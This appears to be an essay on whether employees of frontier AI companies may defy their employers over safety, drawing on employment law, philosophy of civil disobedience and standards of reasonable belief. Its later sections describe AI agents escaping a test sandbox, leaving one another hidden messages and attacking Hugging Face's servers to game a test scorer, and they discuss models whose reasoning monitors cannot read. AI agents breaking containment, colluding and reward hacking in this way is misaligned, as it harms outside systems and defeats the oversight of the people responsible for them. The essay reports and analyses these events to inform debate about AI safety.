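# Whether conscientious objection can justify AI employees in defying their employer on safety grounds

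## What AI employees owe their employers and how they defy them

Conscientious objection means declining to take part in something because one's moral or religious convictions forbid it, as when a conscript refuses to fight or a nurse refuses to assist at an abortion. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By late 2026, their employees faced the question of whether they may defy an employer who assigns work they believe could end in catastrophe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer think anyone can safely release the newest internal models, and that some insiders want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no figure for how many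 colleagues agree with them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back even when that costs it money, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements. Top researchers are so scarce that they hold "enormous leverage over their employers", according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). A few employees have already acted on their views or lost their jobs over them. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

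### The duties

The first obstacle for an objector is the duty to follow instructions. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, this duty has been statutory since 1937. *Section 2856* of the California Labor Code (2025) requires an employee to "substantially comply with all the directions" of the employer concerning the work, except where obedience is impossible or unlawful, or would impose "new and unreasonable burdens upon the employee". The section lists no exception for danger to the public, so its wording does not excuse an engineer who refuses an instruction they consider reckless, unless the recklessness also makes the instruction unlawful. English common law similarly requires employees to obey lawful and reasonable orders. German law requires the employer to use fair discretion in directing the work, which leaves more room for the employee's reasons.

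The other duties are less often in dispute but matter more for some kinds of defiance. Micheli (2023), in *Obligations of Employees under the California Labor Code*, lists them. A paid employee must use ordinary care and diligence, must show a reasonable degree of skill, and must always use such skill as she has, so far as the job requires it. Whatever she acquires by virtue of the job, apart from her pay, belongs to the employer. If she is culpably negligent she owes the employer for the damage. (At a frontier AI company the property in question includes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a copier could carry off on a drive.)

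The California statute imposes only a narrow duty of loyalty, requiring an employee with business of her own similar to her employer's to put the employer's first. The common-law duty is broader. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American case law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship, and may not use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An employee can disagree openly without breaching this duty, for example by telling her manager every week that a project is dangerous.

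The duty of confidentiality comes partly from that rule, partly from trade-secret law and mostly from the agreements that employees sign, and it continues after they leave the job. In AI, it covers the facts that a worried employee would most want an outsider to check. Anthropic recently agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except for some categories, including "model architectures", the internal designs of the models, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

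How much any breach matters depends on what an employer needs in order to dismiss someone. Under *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024), either party may end employment that has no specified term at will. At-will employment is the usual rule in the United States, and it lets an employer dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that the rule by itself does not protect them from most claims of wrongful termination, discrimination or retaliation. Still, the employee must find a law that forbids her dismissal.

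Britain and Germany generally require employers to justify a dismissal, whereas in California an engineer can lose her job over an objection that breached no duty. A British employer must have a fair reason, such as conduct or capability, and must act reasonably in treating it as enough to dismiss. Employees get this protection after two years' service, a period that falls to six months in January 2027. In Germany, in establishments with more than ten employees, a dismissal after the first six months needs a ground in the employee's person or conduct or in the needs of the business. A British or German tribunal will therefore want to know whether an employee's refusal breached a duty.

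### Six forms of defiance

An employee defies her employer when she knowingly departs from an instruction or from a duty she owes. Most dissent among AI staff does not go that far. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. According to the Business Times article *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so an employee who signed was hardly defying her employer. The Irish Times describes other employees who urged their executives to pause, and a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, that wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Asking for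 a pause breaches no duty. The forms of defiance below are ordered from the one that takes least from the employer to the one that takes most.

| Form | What the employer loses | Duty breached |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | One person's work on one project | Following instructions, unless the order falls under an exception |
| Resigning in public | All of that person's work, and some reputation | Usually none |
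| Deliberately working less | Effort that it still pays for and plans around | Diligence and skill; honesty too, if she hides it |
| Striking | The work of many people at once | The duty to work, though the law often suspends or overrides it |
| Disclosing secrets | Control over information, for good | Confidentiality and loyalty |
| Obstruction | The project itself, including the work of willing colleagues | Care of property and loyalty; often the criminal law as well |

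An at-will employee who gives notice and resigns publicly has usually breached no duty. The table includes public resignation because people measure the other acts against it, and because it can involve a breach. Employees breach their contracts if they leave a fixed-term job early, ignore the notice period in a British or German contract, or describe an unreleased model in detail in a farewell post. The Irish Times quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the Coalition, telling AI staff that their choice is whether to leave or "how to use your leverage in staying". Nearly all the other acts in the table use that leverage, and nearly all of them breach some obligation.

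Secretly working less can be worse for an employer than resigning, though it looks milder, because the company keeps relying on an engineer who does half of what she could instead of hiring a replacement. She also breaches her duty to use the skill she has. If she tells her manager that she will put less into the project, she is no longer deceiving the company, and her conduct is closer to a partial refusal.

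The legal standing of strikes varies between countries more than that of any other form of defiance. British courts treat striking as a breach of contract even when the union has followed every rule, though Parliament has added protections. In Germany a lawful strike suspends the duty to work. American federal law protects many strikes, including some by employees who have no union.

Obstruction differs from striking morally as well as in degree. A striker withholds labour that she has a right to withhold. An engineer who corrupts a training run or locks her colleagues out of the computing cluster stops people who want to keep working, using access that her employer gave her to support that work. Disclosing secrets falls somewhere between the two. It lets the work continue, but it cannot be undone, and the person who discloses a secret cannot control whether a regulator or a rival makes more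 use of it.

### Conscientious refusal and civil disobedience

The usual vocabulary for principled disobedience comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in sections 55 to 59 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. Those who commit it address the majority by appealing to principles of justice it already accepts, and they show respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the penalty. Conscientious refusal, Rawls's term for conscientious objection, is noncompliance with a more or less direct legal order. The authorities know about it, but the refuser need not be trying to change anyone's mind, and her grounds may be religious or otherwise personal. Rawls's examples include pacifists and Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to salute the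 flag. He calls concealed disobedience on grounds of conscience "conscientious evasion."

Most of the forms in the table roughly fit Rawls's categories. An engineer who openly declines a task is close to Rawls's conscientious refuser, and one who secretly works at half speed is an evader. An engineer who breaks the law to publish a company secret, under her own name and in order to change public policy, resembles a civil disobedient. Obstruction is neither conscientious refusal nor civil disobedience. Rawls explicitly distinguishes it from civil disobedience because it coerces people instead of appealing to their sense of justice.

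Rawls sets conditions for civil disobedience that an AI employee would find hard to meet. The wrong must be a substantial and clear injustice, above all a violation of equal basic liberties or of fair equality of opportunity. Ordinary political appeals must have failed. Groups with equally good complaints must also hold back if their combined disobedience would wreck respect for the law. Rawls restricts the kind of injustice so that citizens can recognise it on inspection, and he thinks disputes about economic policy usually fail that test because they involve speculative beliefs and masses of statistics. A forecast that some model design will lead to a loss of control looks much more like those disputes than like the denial of a vote. One can reply that imposing a risk of death on people who never agreed to it violates their basic liberties. That would fit the case into Rawls's categories,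 but it would not make the injustice clear to anyone who doubts the forecast.

Rawls is more generous to refusers in this respect, because he lets them act on likelihoods. In section 58, he argues that soldiers may refuse to serve in a particular war if they reasonably and conscientiously believe it is unjust. They may have a duty to refuse if the war's aims are dubious enough and they are likely enough to receive flagrantly unjust commands.

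Rawls does not explicitly rank civil disobedience and conscientious objection. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that people in liberal states have a stronger claim to conscientious objection. For Raz, a right protects people even when they use it badly. Citizens of a liberal state already have lawful ways to take part in politics, so they don't need a further right to break the law for political ends. Their civil disobedience can still be justified, but only if their cause is right. A conscientious objector asks only that the state not force her to do what she thinks is wrong. Respect for her autonomy gives her some claim to that even if she is mistaken, though other people's interests can outweigh it.

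In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Kimberley Brownlee argues instead that suitably restrained civil disobedience has a better claim than private objection to both a moral right and a legal defence. Her test for a sincere moral conviction has four parts: the person acts consistently with it, judges others by it, does not evade the consequences of holding it, and is willing to explain it to those who disagree. The civil disobedient meets this test more clearly than the private objector, who may only want to avoid taking part in something they think is wrong.

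The disagreement has a practical edge for an AI employee. On Raz's view she stands on the firmest ground when she asks to be left out of the project and leaves it there; once she campaigns against it by unlawful means, her justification depends on being correct about the danger. On Brownlee's view the silent request for a transfer is the weaker act, and she strengthens her claim by telling managers and colleagues why. (Telling them is lawful, so Raz would have no complaint about that either.)

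All three philosophers are writing about citizens and states, though, and employment is different. The employee chose the job and signed the contract, so her duty looks more like a promise than a citizen's duty does. She can also leave, as a conscript cannot, which somewhat weakens the complaint that she is being made to act against her conscience. But Raz's argument against a right to disobey also fits employees less well, because it relies on the dissenter's share in political decisions, and employees of an AI company have no vote on what it trains. They can vote as citizens, but that can do little about a training run that starts next month.

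### Justified, excused and protected acts

People who defend an objector often confuse the claim that her act was *justified* with the claim that it was *excused*. A justified act is permissible or even right, all things considered. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it doesn't deserve full blame, for instance because someone had misled her or she acted in panic. J. L. Austin drew this distinction in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956), and it matters to the objector's colleagues as well as to her. They may join in a justified refusal but have no reason to join in one that is merely excusable. An objector who has only an excuse probably owes the employer an apology.

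Legal scholars disagree about whether an honest mistake can be justified or only excused. Suppose an engineer refuses on good evidence and the danger turns out not to exist. The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson holds that justification depends on the facts, so the engineer has at most an excuse. Kent Greenawalt thinks a person who acts on a reasonable belief can be justified even when the belief is false. His view seems more useful for decisions about AI, since nobody can wait for the facts about a catastrophe before choosing, but it depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

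An act is legally protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it, whether or not the act is justified. The law can protect employees who strike over an unreasonable pay demand, and an employee can lose her job without remedy for a refusal that any decent person would admire. A protected or justified act may also fail to help. For example, an engineer may justifiably decline work that a colleague then finishes on schedule.

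### An engineer and an unreadable model

Suppose an engineer works at a frontier AI company in California. Her manager tells her to help train a model with a new design, and she believes the design makes people more likely to lose control of the model.

Her worry has a basis in how current systems work, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains. A large language model passes information forward through a stack of layers, outputs a token (a word or part of one), and repeats. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out working notes, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Human monitors can read these notes, which are the source of much of what is known about the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A technique called recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so that the model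 uses the same layers at least twice before it writes a token. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 and cost less to run, but more of its reasoning happens where no monitor can read it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already loops its layers, and OpenAI reports in its documentation "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Pachocki has responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and on harder problems Astra still writes its reasoning down. The engineer's model would loop so much more heavily that any notes it still wrote would be useless to a monitor. She thinks that such a model could deceive its monitors undetected if it tried. Her managers know that the design is opaque and think that other safeguards will be enough. They can also point out that researchers have not established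 that the chain of thought fully tracks how a model reasons, so losing it may reduce safety less than she supposes.

Suppose also that she has no fixed term, she signed a confidentiality agreement covering the design, no statute forbids training such a model, and several colleagues could do her part. If she refuses, she breaches the duty to follow instructions. She might argue that an order to act against her conscience falls under Section 2856's exception for "new and unreasonable burdens", but the phrase reads more naturally as a limit on how much work an employer can impose, and the harm she fears would fall on everyone. She could resign without breaching any duty. Tuning the model badly on purpose would breach her duties of diligence and skill, describing the design to a journalist would breach confidentiality, and corrupting the training run would damage her employer's property. Under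 the at-will rule alone, her employer could dismiss her for any of these, or for complaining about the design and then training the model exactly as instructed.

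## How strong a belief in danger must be

Whether the engineer may act on her belief that the new design is dangerous depends partly on what standard that belief must meet, and courts and legislatures have set very different ones. The US Supreme Court excused men from military service because they sincerely objected to war, without asking whether they were right. Until 2022, New York protected a whistleblower only if her employer had actually broken the law. The cases below show how honest people fare under each standard, but they don't settle what the engineer may do, because none concerns AI and each depends on the wording of a statute.

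### Sincerity

In the 1960s, American draft law exempted people whose "religious training and belief" made them conscientious opponents of war in any form. It defined such belief by reference to a Supreme Being and excluded essentially political, sociological or philosophical views. Seeger, one of three objectors in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Seeger* (1965), told his draft board that he preferred to leave open whether a Supreme Being existed. He professed a devotion to goodness and virtue for their own sakes. A trial court convicted him of refusing induction, but the Supreme Court held that he qualified for the exemption because his belief was sincere and filled the same place in his life as belief in God fills in an orthodox believer's. Draft boards could ask whether a man really held a belief and whether it was religious in his own scheme of things, but they could not reject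 it as false or incomprehensible.

Welsh went further and denied that his objection was religious at all. An appeals court accepted that he held his beliefs as strongly as religious people hold theirs, but it upheld his conviction, which carried a three-year prison sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Welsh v. United States* (1970), by a vote that Oyez lists as 5–3. Four of the five justices in the majority read the statute to cover deeply held moral and ethical beliefs. The fifth, Justice Harlan, thought the statute's wording did not allow that reading but that the Constitution required the same result.

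These rulings only partly help the engineer. Seeger's examiners could not question the truth of his belief because it was a belief about how to live. The Court wrote that the government decides whether a war is wrong on political or economic grounds, and that an individual's conviction had never overridden the state's on such matters. Welsh softened this by allowing an objection to rest substantially on public policy if it also rested on moral principle. The engineer's objection combines a moral principle, that nobody may gamble with strangers' lives, with a prediction that this design is such a gamble. A test of sincerity suits the principle, but her sincerity is not evidence for the prediction, which experiments can partly test.

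The exemption also covered only people who opposed all war. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Ehlert v. United States*, noted that after *Gillette v. United States* (1971) an objection to one particular war did not qualify. An engineer who refuses to train one model but would train another is more like someone who objects to a particular war than someone who opposes all war.

### A reasonable belief that may be mistaken

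British whistleblowing law protects a worker who discloses information that, in her "reasonable belief", tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal decided whether that belief must also be correct. Babula, an American lecturer, heard from students that his predecessor had used business lessons to teach religion, had separated Muslim from non-Muslim students, and had wished for an attack on London like that of 11 September. Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI, told the college in writing that he had done so, and later claimed unfair dismissal. He thought his predecessor had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred. The tribunal chairman found that at worst the man had incited religious hatred, which was not yet a crime. The chairman rejected the claim because an earlier appeal ruling, *Kraus v Penna Plc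 and Another* (2003), had held that a reasonable belief in a legal obligation could not protect a worker if the obligation did not exist. Babula's first appeal failed.

The Court of Appeal overturned that part of Kraus. Lord Justice Wall wrote that "a belief may be reasonably held and yet be wrong", as quoted in Mondaq's *protection when whistle blows but no foul*, and he thought it unrealistic to expect people on a factory floor to know the criminal law in detail. A tribunal must decide whether the worker believed that the information met the statutory test and whether that belief was objectively reasonable. At the time, it also had to find that the worker had acted in good faith. Only the question of what the worker believed is subjective, although Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *whistleblowing kraus v penna* (2007), a contemporary summary, called the whole test subjective. An engineer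 who sincerely feared a loss of control because of a dream would still lose, because the belief would not be reasonable.

### The expert's belief

Whether a belief is reasonable depends on who holds it. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who goes into hospital with a sports injury and dies on the operating table. A bystander might reasonably infer that somebody had been negligent. A surgeon who knows the risks of the procedure might not. Her training gives her view more weight, but it also means she would have to look at the records before alleging negligence.

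Korashi was an obstetrician and gynaecologist who had campaigned for years against a consultant, Mr A. In 2006 he told the police that Mr A's incompetence had led to four deaths. Mr A had not operated on three of the four patients, and the expert who reviewed the cases thought that Korashi had made the allegation without knowing what was in the hospital records. The appeal tribunal held that if he had read the records, they did not support him, and if he hadn't, he had no reasonable basis for so grave a charge. It also upheld a finding of bad faith. A team from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had recommended that Mr A retrain for two years, so Korashi's general worry about him had some basis, but the specific accusation was still unreasonable.

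A doctor can lose a case in the same way over her own data. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Therese Mary William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2024), a consultant who cared for newborn babies had supervised an audit of a dangerous bowel disease. She told her managers that the audit showed rates above the national average and that a few babies had died after a colleague fed them too quickly. The audit had found rates above those of high-income countries in general, not the national average. The employment tribunal heard evidence of one death, and nothing linked it to the colleague's feeding regime. It held that her belief was not objectively reasonable, and the appeal judge agreed.

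Both rulings strongly affect AI engineers, who are experts and often run the tests themselves. If an engineer's own evaluation finds that a monitor misses deception in 3% of trials, she cannot reasonably report only that monitoring has failed. But a tribunal should give her explanation of why 3% is alarming more weight than it would give a stranger's.

### Objective evidence, and being right

An expert's belief can be reasonable even if she cannot show anyone else why. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the US Supreme Court required more than a reasonable belief. Foremen at a Pennsylvania coal mine had recorded normal airflow when it had dropped sharply, and low airflow can let explosive gas build up. When the company allowed the foremen back to work, the miners walked out. Their union's contract sent disputes to arbitration, and the Court inferred from this a promise not to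 strike over them. But under a federal statute, stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" does not count as a strike. An appeals court had thought an honest fear sufficient. The Supreme Court held that the union must produce "ascertainable, objective evidence" that such conditions exist, because otherwise any sincere fear, however unfounded, would release workers from their promise.

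The records had in fact been falsified, but the miners also had to show that the foremen's presence made the mine abnormally dangerous. An AI employee might likewise be able to document a lapse but still have to show that it creates the danger she infers. She also has a difficulty the miners didn't, because much of her evidence is confidential and some of it may be an intuition about how models behave that she can't easily put into a report.

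New York's whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, used to be stricter still. It protected an employee who disclosed, or refused to take part in, a violation of law that created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that the employee had to prove an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief in one. An employee who was right about the danger could therefore still lose if the dangerous practice was legal. The legislature amended the statute, and since January 2022 it has covered an employee who reasonably believes either that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses such a danger.

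The old rule, which required employees to be right in fact about the danger, had some merit, since a false alarm does real harm to an employer who has done nothing unlawful. But it gave employees almost no guidance when they had to choose, and if a warning prevents the harm, the employee can't point to that harm as proof of being right. It is also unclear what being "right in fact" would mean for a one-in-ten chance of disaster, since even when the estimate is perfect, no disaster follows nine times out of ten.

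### Facts, evidence and beliefs

Philosophers also disagree about this question more generally. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), distinguishes three senses in which an act can be wrong. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong given all the morally relevant facts, known or not. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that the agent's beliefs about those facts are true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that the facts are what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe they are.

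The engineer in the earlier example refuses on good evidence, but the design is in fact harmless. If only danger could have justified breaking her promise to her employer, her refusal is wrong relative to the facts but right relative to her evidence and her beliefs. If she had ignored three sound tests that cleared the design, her refusal would be right only relative to her beliefs. The draft cases roughly match the belief-relative sense, Babula the evidence-relative sense, and the old New York rule the fact-relative sense. The Gateway requirement has no clear counterpart because it concerns what one person can show another.

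Judith Jarvis Thomson defends the fact-relative view in "Imposing Risks" (1986). When a friend asks what she ought to do, we try to find out the facts rather than just consult her beliefs, and we correct her if we know something she doesn't. That seems right about advice. An engineer who asks a colleague whether she ought to refuse wants to know whether the model is dangerous, not just whether refusing fits what she already believes.

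Michael Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), replies with a case adapted from Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient with a minor complaint drug A, which will help a little, or one of two other drugs. One of those will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which. She plainly ought to give drug A, though she is certain that one of the others would be better for him. Zimmerman concludes that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to her. The engineer may face a similar choice if she can continue, try to get the project cancelled, or ask for a month of further tests. She may be right to ask for the tests, even though they would waste a month if the design is safe and cancelling now would be better if it is lethal.

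Zimmerman's view seems better for anyone who has to decide, because they can't wait for the facts. The same reason favoured Greenawalt's account of justification over Robinson's. Thomson's point about advice is still a reason to look for more evidence before acting. The agent's beliefs matter mainly to blame, as Parfit himself holds, so a sincere but careless false alarm may be partly excused without being justified.

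### Who pays for a mistake

A natural proposal is to let the standard depend on who would be harmed if the belief were wrong. If the engineer resigns over a danger that does not exist, she loses her salary and has mostly herself to blame. If she publishes the design or wrecks a training run over the same imaginary danger, she harms other people, who can fairly ask for a reason beyond her sincerity, one that doesn't depend on trusting her. On this proposal, sincere belief is enough to justify withdrawing at her own expense, but she needs better evidence as more of the harm falls on others.

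British law has something like this scale. The Employment Appeal Tribunal explained in Korashi that the statute sets fairly weak conditions for disclosures to a worker's own employer and stricter ones for most disclosures outside it. A worker who goes to a body not designated to receive such disclosures must reasonably believe that the information, and every allegation in it, is substantially true.

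But almost every refusal burdens other people. When the army excused Seeger, it presumably drafted another man. If the engineer refuses, her colleagues have to do her share of the work, and if she was the person most likely to notice a flaw in the model, her absence could make the public less safe. Her sincerity can give her a claim not to be forced to do the work, at least where others can absorb the loss, but it cannot show that leaving was the right choice. The proposal is plausible as a rule about when to tolerate an objector, but much weaker as a rule about when she is justified.

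The proposal also leaves out the harm to other people if the danger is real and she stays silent, which may be far greater than an employer's loss from a delayed project. One could compare the two directly. Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of the risk that her act would remove, and *C* the loss her act would cause, measured on the same scale as *H*. The act is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. With a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, an act that removes a hundredth of the risk saves one life on average. Even when *C* is large, this test does not require the disaster to be probable.

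If expected deaths were the only test, though, almost any fear could justify almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a frightened person can always claim that such a chance exists. The test must also consider how well the evidence supports her estimate. An aircraft engineer with good test data may have excellent grounds for believing in a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, while a colleague who is 90% sure that the wings will fall off may have none. An act that burdens others should require better evidence, while the probability of harm should be weighed with everything else. A rule that required a high probability before anyone could burden others would forbid the engineer from grounding a plane that fails once in a thousand flights.

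### When is harm likely?

Many statutes specify how great the chance must be, usually with the word "likely". Kraus was advising Syltone and warned that it could breach employment law. The statute protected disclosures tending to show that someone was "likely to fail" to comply with a legal obligation. According to Personnel Today's *This week’s case round-up*, the appeal tribunal held that "likely" required more than a possibility or a risk, and that the information had to tend to show that a breach was more probable than not. Kraus had believed only that there was a risk, so he lost. Babula removed the rule that the obligation must exist, but it did not lower the standard from "likely" to "possible".

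Even within British whistleblowing law, "likely" has more than one meaning. A dismissed whistleblower can ask for interim relief, which keeps her pay going until the full hearing, if she is "likely" to win. Here it means something nearer to certainty than mere probability, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed in *Ministry of Justice v Sarfraz* (2011). The judge in the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* called the word a "possibly unhelpful" term of art.

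Now suppose that the engineer works in her company's London office and reasonably believes there is a 10% chance that the new model, if released, will escape human control and kill people. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will release it, so she puts the chance of deaths at 8%. If a statute protected only the belief that people are likely to be *harmed*, she would fall far short, however careful her estimate. Such a statute would also tempt people to exaggerate, because a colleague who claimed a 60% chance would have the right sort of belief, though he would still have to show that it was reasonable.

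The British statute instead covers information tending to show that anyone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A company endangers people if it exposes them to a risk, even if no harm follows. The engineer thinks it 80% probable that the company will expose the public to a one-in-ten chance of death, so she believes that people are likely to be endangered even on the strict Kraus reading of "likely". If the company had already released the model, she could say that people *are being* endangered and would not need the word "likely". That claim is harder to justify during training, unless the model could already do harm from inside the company.

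Whether someone has been endangered, in the ordinary sense of the word, depends on the evidence. Suppose a man spins the cylinder of a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. We would say that he endangered the stranger, even though the bullet's position is fixed once the cylinder stops and the chamber is empty nine times out of ten. The employer may reply that the 10% reflects only the engineer's ignorance, since the finished model either will deceive its monitors or won't. This again takes the fact-relative view, now of the word "endangered", and it implies only a 10% chance that anyone is in danger, which is not "likely". But a law meant to bring out warnings in time has good reason to follow the ordinary meaning.

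Endangering people does not seem to require injuring them, but not every risk counts, or every drive to work would endanger the neighbours. The tribunal in the William case accepted that the doctor reasonably believed a missed handover between consultants, which she linked to a chickenpox alert on the ward, endangered health or safety. She lost on that complaint because it had not influenced how the hospital treated her. A well-supported 10% chance of mass death is a much stronger case than a missed handover, but a speculative one-in-a-million chance probably is not.

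Even the wording about legal obligations can cover a small chance of harm if the obligation is a duty not to create risks. Section 3 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers, so far as is reasonably practicable, not to expose the public to risks to their health or safety. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough for a breach. If that duty applies to releasing a model, a company that takes a 10% chance with people's lives could be almost certain to breach it. American wording can have a similar effect. New York's amended section 740 and California's SB 53, a recent law on frontier AI, both refer to a "danger", and neither expressly requires the harm to be more likely than not.

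The engineer should therefore state her fear as a probability. She could write to her manager that releasing the model would expose the public to roughly a one-in-ten chance of a fatal loss of control, and attach the tests behind the figure. The British statute's wording can cover a danger described this way. If she wrote that the model will kill people, she would be claiming more than she believes, and an expert in her position would struggle to defend it.

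## Testing the belief that an AI project is dangerous

If an engineer tells her manager that a model has a one-in-ten chance of a fatal loss of control, he will ask where the number comes from. She can check whether she has an answer by writing down the harm she expects, how the project would cause it, her evidence for each step, the best evidence against her view, and anything she knows that a well-informed outsider doesn't.

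### A claim about one model

"AI could kill everyone" doesn't specify how that would happen. Suppose the engineer has a more specific fear. She thinks the looped model, released as a coding agent, may learn to break rules to finish its tasks, that monitors may miss this because they can't read its reasoning, and that it may then break into hospital or power systems, causing deaths. She gives the first step a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third a 40% chance if both happen. The chance of all three is then 10%.

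Now suppose that with a readable model the monitors would miss the habit only 20% of the time. The same multiplication gives 4%, so the opaque design adds six percentage points, and the other four would be there with any model of similar ability. The figures are invented, but they show that an objection to this *design* can rest only on the six points it adds. If she objects because of the other four, she is objecting to building capable agents at all, and she has the same reason to refuse to work on the company's other models.

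Breaking the claim up also shows her what to test. She could train a small looped model, plant a rule-breaking habit in it and count how often the monitors notice. If they do nearly as well as on an ordinary model, she should drop most of her objection. She should also consider what her managers would say, for instance that limits on network access work whether or not anyone can read the model's reasoning. (Multiplying has its own trap. If she forgets a route to the harm, her total will be too low, and a manager who keeps adding steps can make any disaster look improbable.)

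Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on particular choices and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he says, the risks can be "very small" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Even someone who finds that far too optimistic can accept that an employee can object to a particular choice if the risk depends on choices.

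An employee may also believe that the danger lies more in later models than in the present one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems for today's systems. An employee who agrees with him on both points has to explain how this project brings dangerous later models closer, which is a different claim from saying the present model will hurt someone.

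### The Hugging Face incident

AI employees became much more worried after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it let them fetch software packages through an internal server. The agents found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet and left messages for one another in its storage. They then found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, exploited flaws in its systems and ran their own commands on dozens of its servers.

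Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the right answers by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

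OpenAI calls this a "warning shot", evidence that without proper safeguards capable agents can get round technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. The incident supports the belief that running such agents with weak containment is dangerous. It gives much weaker support to the belief that AI will kill everyone, because the agents were pursuing a test score. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). But the incident does not establish the worst that such agents would do, since Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether they would have done greater harm in other circumstances.

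The best contrary evidence is that OpenAI had left many of its safeguards off. It later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during this test, and found that the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that read its models' chain of thought, but it had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company at fault is making this claim in hindsight, and it had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation. Still, the evidence makes the incident look more like a failure to use safeguards than proof that nobody can control such models.

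But much of that reassurance depends on monitors that read the chain of thought, and the design of the engineer's model would prevent them from doing so. OpenAI's finding about its monitors is therefore a reason to worry less about models with a readable chain of thought and more about hers. The hundredfold reduction may still apply to her model, because instructions and access controls don't need a readable chain of thought, but someone would have to test that.

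Some OpenAI employees had better evidence than this before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A member of the May team who objected to restarting the tests until someone explained the messages could have pointed to a specific harm, the few steps that would lead to it, and logs as proof, without needing any opinion about extinction.

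An employee who cites an incident should ask the same questions METR wants independent investigators to ask. According to The Decoder, these include which safeguards were active, whether the agent would have behaved worse in other conditions, and whether its training caused the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could answer only some of these questions. Their agreed scope excluded the behaviour's origins in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could redact what they published, and they relied heavily on AI agents, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the records.

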